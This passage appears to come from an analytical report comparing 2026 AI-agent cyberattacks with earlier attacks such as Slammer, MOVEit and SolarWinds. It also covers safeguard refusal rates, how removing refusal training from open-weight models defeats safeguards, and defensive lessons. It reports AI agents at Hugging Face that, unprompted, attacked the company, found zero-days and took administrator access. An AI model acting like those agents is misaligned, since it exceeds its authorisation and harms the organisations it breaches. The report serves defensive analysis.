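Attackers may not have been able to get the best models. AISI wrote in May that access to "today's controlled capabilities" might spread over time. GTG-50020 and the person who attacked Perplexity both tried to get the models they wanted and failed.

Safeguards make the best models less useful to attackers, even those who can open an account. Anthropic says its safeguards greatly reduce what Mythos can do for an attacker. When OpenAI tested its models with requests designed to get forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A determined attacker can keep trying, but every attempt gives the company another chance to notice the account. AISI's results with safeguards switched off may therefore show much more hacking ability than a criminal could get from the same models.

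Timing may also explain some of the lag. Anthropic's report covers cases up to August 2026, and investigations take time, so misuse of a model released that summer may not appear in it.

#### Open-weight models

Safeguards offer much less protection once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then run a copy privately and remove its refusal training, and the developer cannot ban users or withdraw the model.

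AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The best open-weight model at the time of its tests was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. It matched Opus 4.6, from February, on narrow tasks, but only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on the cyber ranges. Lyptus Research estimated a lag of 5.7 months for the earlier GLM-5.

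If the gap stayed the same, an open-weight model as good as April's Mythos Preview would have been due between August and November 2026. One as good as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November, would follow between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps. In July, AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, another leading model, still trailed the best closed American models.

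#### Attackers who don't need the best model

Many attackers have little reason to wait for a stronger model. AISI calculated that an attempt at a range with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker trying weak passwords on thousands of gateways will probably get more from a model as cheap as DeepSeek V4-Pro than from one that can break into Zero Energy. This is consistent with the British agency's account of AI-assisted attacks since September, which, according to Martin, found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses.

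Defenders have also used the delay to find and repair flaws. Martin reports that the maintainers of Linux's core software patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month that autumn, and that the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, credits AI with speeding up such work. Attackers who get a stronger model later will find fewer of those flaws, at least at companies that install the patches.

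## How these attacks compare with earlier ones in speed, scale, skill and novelty

Three attacks from long before language models provide a baseline for the recent ones. A worm infected tens of thousands of machines in minutes, a data theft hit thousands of organisations at once, and spies watched government agencies for months without anyone noticing.

### Three attacks without language models

The SQL Slammer worm started spreading on 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimated that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, before the worm's own traffic slowed its spread. It infected at least 75,000 machines in total. Slammer had no instructions to steal or destroy anything, but the traffic alone led to cancelled flights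 and failing cash machines.

The worm was only 376 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph, and used a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier. Two mistakes in the code that chose targets kept each copy from reaching large parts of the internet, but this hardly mattered because other copies covered the parts it missed.

MOVEit is a program that organisations use to transfer files. Its maker disclosed a critical flaw and released a patch on 31 May 2023, but a criminal gang called Clop was already using the flaw to steal data. TechTarget's *Clop MoveIt Transfer attacks affect over 2,000 organizations* gives an early count of 2,095 organisations and about 62 million people. By November the count had reached 2,620 organisations and 77.2 million people, according to CyberMaterial (2023). The preparation took much longer than the attack. Clop seems to have been testing the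 attack since 2021, according to Tech Newsday's *MOVEit zero-day compromises 600 organizations and 40 million individuals* (2023).

The SVR, the Russian intelligence service linked to GTG-20006, carried out the third attack. *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), by the GAO, the American government's audit office, dates the start to January 2019, when the SVR got into SolarWinds, a Texan company whose program Orion monitors computer networks. In February 2020, the attackers began adding malicious code to Orion's updates. The code stayed dormant for about two weeks on each customer's network, then sent back information that the attackers used to decide whether to continue. Nearly 18,000 customers could have received the code, but the attackers broke into fewer than 100, including nine federal agencies. SolarWinds described the attack as "manually executed",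 according to ITPro's *SolarWinds hackers first breached systems in September 2019*.

The best recent comparison is the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents' own records show that they chose the steps themselves.

| | Slammer, 2003 | SolarWinds, 2019–2020 | Hugging Face, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What chose the steps | A fixed program of 376 bytes | People | Hundreds of AI agents |
| Speed | 90% of vulnerable machines in 10 minutes | About 14 months from first access to the first malicious updates | From one server to administrator access in several clusters in under 13 hours |
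| Reach | At least 75,000 machines | Fewer than 100 customers, including nine federal agencies | Mainly one company, with 41 of its production servers |
| Time before defenders acted | Under an hour at many sites | About 22 months until discovery | About two and a half days until Hugging Face shut the agents out |
| Main damage | Network outages | Espionage | Stolen credentials, private code and limited internal data |

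The agents were far faster than the SVR and far slower than the worm. They reached fewer organisations than either.

### Speed inside a network

CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, the time between an attacker's first access and first move to another machine. In criminal intrusions it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. The company calls the 2025 average a 65% increase in speed from 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year.

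The attacker who used CyberStrikeAI against an internet provider in 2026 placed webshells on three more servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News. That is faster than the 2025 average but much slower than the 2025 record. However, the measurements start at different points, because Microsoft's timings begin with the first recovered command.

Another measure fell much further, for reasons unrelated to AI. Criminals who break into a company often pass their access to a second group, which then steals the data or installs ransomware. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, explains that the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the initial infection. Mandiant adds that the two groups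 increasingly work together directly instead of trading access on underground markets.

### From patch to exploit

Slammer's victims had six months to install the patch before the attack, while MOVEit's users had no time. Mandiant tracks this interval as the mean time to exploit, the average time between a patch's release and the first known exploitation of the flaw. It fell from 63 days in 2018 to an estimated minus seven days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, meaning that attackers on average struck a week before the patch.

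A few long-running secret attacks can greatly lower such an average. If attackers used one flaw 30 days before its patch and two others four and five days after theirs, the mean would be minus seven days, even though two of the three patches came first. For a company deciding how quickly to install updates, the time attackers need to exploit a flaw after its patch is released matters more than this average.

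The gap between disclosure and mass exploitation also fell from weeks to days in the second half of 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026). Criminals were exploiting one flaw in a popular website-building tool within about 48 hours of its disclosure, using it to install programs that generate cryptocurrency on other people's machines.

Attackers can also exploit flaws that defenders find with AI. In early 2026, an AI research agent found a serious flaw in software from BeyondTrust, a security company. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups within seven. The researchers he quotes thought attackers might be using models to study patches and write exploits quickly, but did not claim to have shown this for BeyondTrust, where AI's only documented role was finding the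 flaw.

### The jump in exploited zero-days

Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. These figures depend on what Google counts.

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available. This is slightly broader than the definition used here, because it can include flaws the software's maker already knew about. The paper counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The number showed no clear trend while models were improving quickly.

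If zero-days turned up independently at a steady average of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would happen only about once in 35 years. But they often arrive in groups. Charrier and colleagues describe attacks that needed three or more flaws to achieve one goal, and each flaw adds one to the total. A few such attacks in August could account for much of the excess over 11. They would less easily account for the earlier months of 2026, which were also above the 2025 average.

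The August figure is also hard to reconcile with a September report from Google Threat Intelligence Group, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation. By Google's count, attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. According to Greig, Google attributed the rise to attackers quickly exploiting dangerous flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days".

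But 11 zero-days a month for seven months, plus 22 in August, makes about 99. If both counts draw on the same list, zero-days made up 70% of the exploited flaws in 2026 and 71% in 2025. The monthly numbers of zero-days and n-days would then each have risen by about two-thirds from 2025 to 2026. Google may have learned of more of August's zero-days after it finished the September study.

### Why such figures can't identify the cause

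None of these series records whether the attacker used AI. They show that something changed, and several other explanations are available.

Better detection alone could raise the count of zero-days. Charrier and colleagues count only those that someone detected and disclosed, and they revise the numbers when past attacks come to light.

In 2025, for the first time, Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days to companies that sell spyware than to traditional state espionage groups. A government that can't find zero-days itself can buy access to them from these companies. The more customers the companies have, the more zero-days investigators will see in use.

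Better security in one place can push attackers elsewhere. Flaws in other companies' software accounted for 2.9% of the break-ins Google Cloud studied on its platform in the first half of 2025 and 44.5% in the second half. Google Cloud suggested that its stronger default settings, rather than AI, had caused the rise by closing easier routes. That explanation reflects well on Google, but it is plausible because break-ins through weak or missing passwords fell over the same period.

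CrowdStrike reports 89% more attacks in 2025 by adversaries that used AI, but this may not mean that AI increased the total number of attacks. For example, if ten groups each carry out ten attacks a year and the number of groups using AI rises from two to four, attacks by AI-using groups double from 20 to 40 while the total stays at 100. CrowdStrike also says that most attackers who adopted AI increased their number of attacks, which is better evidence, though ambitious groups may have been more likely both to adopt AI and to expand.

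Greig reports that the number of newly disclosed flaws also rose, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Each disclosure can lead to a patch, which attackers can study. AI could therefore have caused part of the rise in exploitation by helping defenders find flaws, even if no attacker had used a model.

To separate these causes, investigators would need to say how many of August's 22 zero-days showed evidence of AI use, such as the invented severity score in the exploit Google reported in May. Otto's account doesn't include that number.

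### Victims per operator

Well before AI, one program or one gang could reach thousands of victims. The Slammer worm and Clop's MOVEit attack did so because each exploited software that all its victims used. Clop didn't need to learn how each organisation's network worked, since MOVEit already held files worth stealing.

The SVR could have used the SolarWinds attack to break into nearly 18,000 organisations, but it followed up on fewer than 100. One possible reason is labour, because each further victim needed people to explore the network and read what they found. The SVR may also have been cautious, since more intrusions would have raised the chance of discovery, and it was interested mainly in organisations with valuable intelligence. With AI agents exploring the networks, it could have handled more victims, but it might not have wanted to.

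The best-known group to appear both with and without AI, the SVR and its presumed successors, broke into more organisations in its earlier operation without AI than in its one known operation with AI agents. In the later operation, Anthropic found just over 20 target organisations and eight mail thefts by GTG-20006. This is only weak evidence against AI increasing the group's reach, because the two operations had different aims and Anthropic could see only part of the second.

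The increase in reach is clearer among criminals. One ShinyHunters affiliate took data from roughly 200 customers of a single provider, using AI agents for most of the work. The MOVEit attack had more than ten times as many victims, but they all ran the same software, while the affiliate may have had to handle data arranged differently for each customer.

Anthropic thinks this matters most for unusual systems. It argues in its September report that obscurity no longer protects anyone, because AI makes unfamiliar configurations easy to understand. Moore and colleagues made a similar point in 2003, when they calculated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect every machine running a program in under an hour, even if there were fewer than 20,000 of them. Before Slammer, such programs seemed poor targets for a worm, because a randomly chosen address would rarely lead to a machine running one.

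But a worm was still only worth writing if thousands of machines had the same flaw. The internet provider's attacker broke in through an application the provider had written for itself, so there may have been only one copy. A skilled person could always have attacked it, but their time might have been better spent elsewhere. If an agent can do that work cheaply, a home-made parcel tracker at Pellworth Haulage is worth attacking too.

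### Skill and novelty

The SVR's 2020 attack used more novel techniques than most of the AI-run attacks. SolarWinds found that the attackers had changed its Orion software during the automated build, without altering the stored source code. They had been inside the company's systems for at least nine months before a test run in October 2019, and they waited until February 2020 to start tampering with the real updates.

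Microsoft described the techniques used against the internet provider as "largely familiar". Most of the criminals who used Claude also broke in using lost passwords and old flaws. The exceptions include the hacktivist's WordPress exploit and the zero-days that OpenAI's agents found on their way to Hugging Face.

The Slammer worm showed that a destructive attack could take little skill. Its writers made a mistake in copying a standard formula for generating random numbers, but the worm still disrupted airlines and banks. They depended on finding a flaw unusually well suited to a fast worm. Most attackers found no such flaw and had to choose between mass attacks that needed little knowledge of each victim and careful ones that needed a lot.

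Models may be reducing the time a careful attack takes. Google Cloud describes a supply-chain attack in late 2025 in which the attackers used a language model to help search for credentials. They went from a software developer's computer to full control of the victim's cloud environment in under 72 hours. The SVR spent more than a year preparing the SolarWinds attack, but it was targeting many organisations and wanted to stay hidden, so the 2025 attack doesn't show that attackers with a model could carry out an operation like SolarWinds in three days.

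Anthropic tries to measure these differences by how much AI adds to an attack's speed, scale and depth. It also says that investigators can no longer infer much about who is behind an attack from its sophistication. They used to suspect a state in an attack like the one on SolarWinds because few others had the staff and patience. If smaller groups can buy some of that ability, investigators will have to rely more on the attackers' targets, language and mistakes.

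### Adapting to an unfamiliar system

Slammer was fast partly because each copy sent messages to one address after another without waiting for replies. It could do this because a single message was enough to infect a machine. But it had no way to detect that its target selection was faulty, or to try a different attack on a patched machine.

More complicated attack programs do respond to results. A script can try a second password after the first fails, or skip a machine that runs the wrong version. But somebody has to foresee each situation and write a response to it. If Pellworth's technician had given the payroll server an odd name and moved its data to an unusual folder, such a script might well find nothing and stop. In the SolarWinds attack, people dealt with such surprises.

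The attacker at the internet provider dealt with such problems in minutes. The attacker repaired a search tool that had failed on addresses in an unexpected format, and tested another home-made program against a simulated reply before using it. A person could also do each of these things, and Microsoft couldn't establish which ones the agents did.

The records from two other attacks are clearer. Cairn's agents tried to break into Perplexity for hours at a time without a person choosing their next step, and returned to routes they had abandoned. At Hugging Face, agents that nobody had told to attack the company worked out how its systems fitted together and shared what they learned. In both attacks, the agents responded sensibly, without human direction, to something nobody had planned for. Nothing in the three older attacks matches this, and it is the best candidate for a difference in kind.

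An agent that adapts without a person can't spread as fast as a worm, because it has to wait for each result and then for a model to process it. It could, however, write a fast program to do the spreading. The agents at Hugging Face adapted without a person, but most of their attempts failed.

### Stealth and damage

The SVR went undetected for about 22 months. Google Cloud describes an Iranian-linked group that kept its access to one victim for over two years, and attackers linked to a Chinese group who stayed hidden for at least 18 months. Known attacks run with agent frameworks have been much more conspicuous, and defenders contained the one on the internet provider within hours.

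The comparison is a little unfair, because quiet attacks take longer to appear in the record. Kutscher reports that in 2025 attackers typically spent 14 days inside a network before anyone noticed, up from 11 the year before. In espionage cases the median was 122 days. The frameworks spread mainly in the autumn of 2026, so a spy who started using one on 1 October might not be noticed until the end of January 2027, even if detection took no longer than that median.

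AI-run attacks have also done less damage than the worst earlier ones. None of the cases described here grounded flights or shut down cash machines, as Slammer did. The largest theft CrowdStrike reported for 2025 was $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency, which North Korean attackers stole by tampering with software that the victim trusted. CrowdStrike does not attribute the theft to AI in its summary. The Mexican case may have exposed more personal records than MOVEit, if Gambit's figure of 195 million is right, but the number of records exposed is a poor measure of how many people suffered harm.

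### A threshold, or old attacks done faster

Otto reports that Google's earlier accounts had mostly described attackers using AI to speed up work that people still directed. Google Threat Intelligence Group's November 2026 report, "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold", described exploit_agent going from studying a patch to breaking in without anyone in charge. Google also saw open-source frameworks used against an American aerospace organisation and several organisations in Asia, and thought it highly likely that such attacks would continue worldwide.

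Kutscher attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to basic human and organisational failures, and did not consider it the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI". The evidence from that year supports him. Exploits were the most common way in, accounting for 32% of intrusions, followed by deceptive phone calls at 11%, and neither required a language model.

Kutscher also works for Google, and his account differs from the November report mostly because the two cover different periods and questions. He was explaining why break-ins succeeded in 2025, while the report was mainly about who, or what, directed some of the attacks in 2026. Both accounts can be right, since an attack can be directed in a new way and still succeed only because somebody left a password exposed.

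People who stress continuity can point out that the defences haven't changed. An updated gateway with a strong password and a second login check would have stopped many of the attackers described here, whether or not they used AI. Several of the industry's speed figures also showed attacks getting faster before agents became common. If the recent attacks are faster versions of old ones, companies need to do what security specialists have recommended for decades.

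That argument is right about most of the techniques, but it understates the effect of speed. Google Cloud now recommends blocking attacks on a newly disclosed flaw within 24 hours and installing the full patch within 72. A small firm that installs updates once a week will often miss both deadlines, so its basic security has become inadequate even though its network hasn't changed.

The case that these attacks cross a threshold is strongest on autonomy, since records show agents choosing their own steps. It is weaker on reach, since worms and mass thefts have still affected the most victims. Agents may have widened the range of systems that attackers find worth the effort, but the evidence for that so far comes from a small number of cases.

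### What defenders gain from the same models

The ability to understand an unfamiliar system is at least as useful to the system's owner as to an attacker. Charrier and colleagues expect AI agents to find unknown flaws and help patch them before attackers can use them. An AI agent found the BeyondTrust flaw, and attackers were using it four days after its disclosure, which shows why fast patching matters.

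Defenders have some natural advantages. A software maker can have a model read all of its code before release, while an attacker often has to work with the finished product. One fix can also protect every customer who installs it. But the maker has to find and fix many flaws, because an attacker may need only one.

MOVEit's flaw was of a well-known type, so a language model reviewing the code might have found it before Clop did, which could have spared more than 2,600 organisations. The review would have had to happen early, because the gang seems to have had a two-year head start.

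Reviewing the source code would not have exposed the SVR's changes to Orion, since the malicious code was never in the stored source. SolarWinds responded by building its software in three separate environments and checking that the results match, which doesn't depend on AI. An agent watching the company's network might have noticed the intruders sooner. Even a slow one would have had time, because they were there for more than a year before the first tampered update went out.

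Slammer used a flaw that Microsoft had already found and fixed, so finding more flaws would not have stopped it. Its victims needed to install the patch. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against fast worms had to be automatic, because no administrator could react in time. An agent that tests and installs updates overnight could help a firm like Pellworth more than one that finds new flaws, though the firm would have to trust it with the administrator's rights that an intruder wants.
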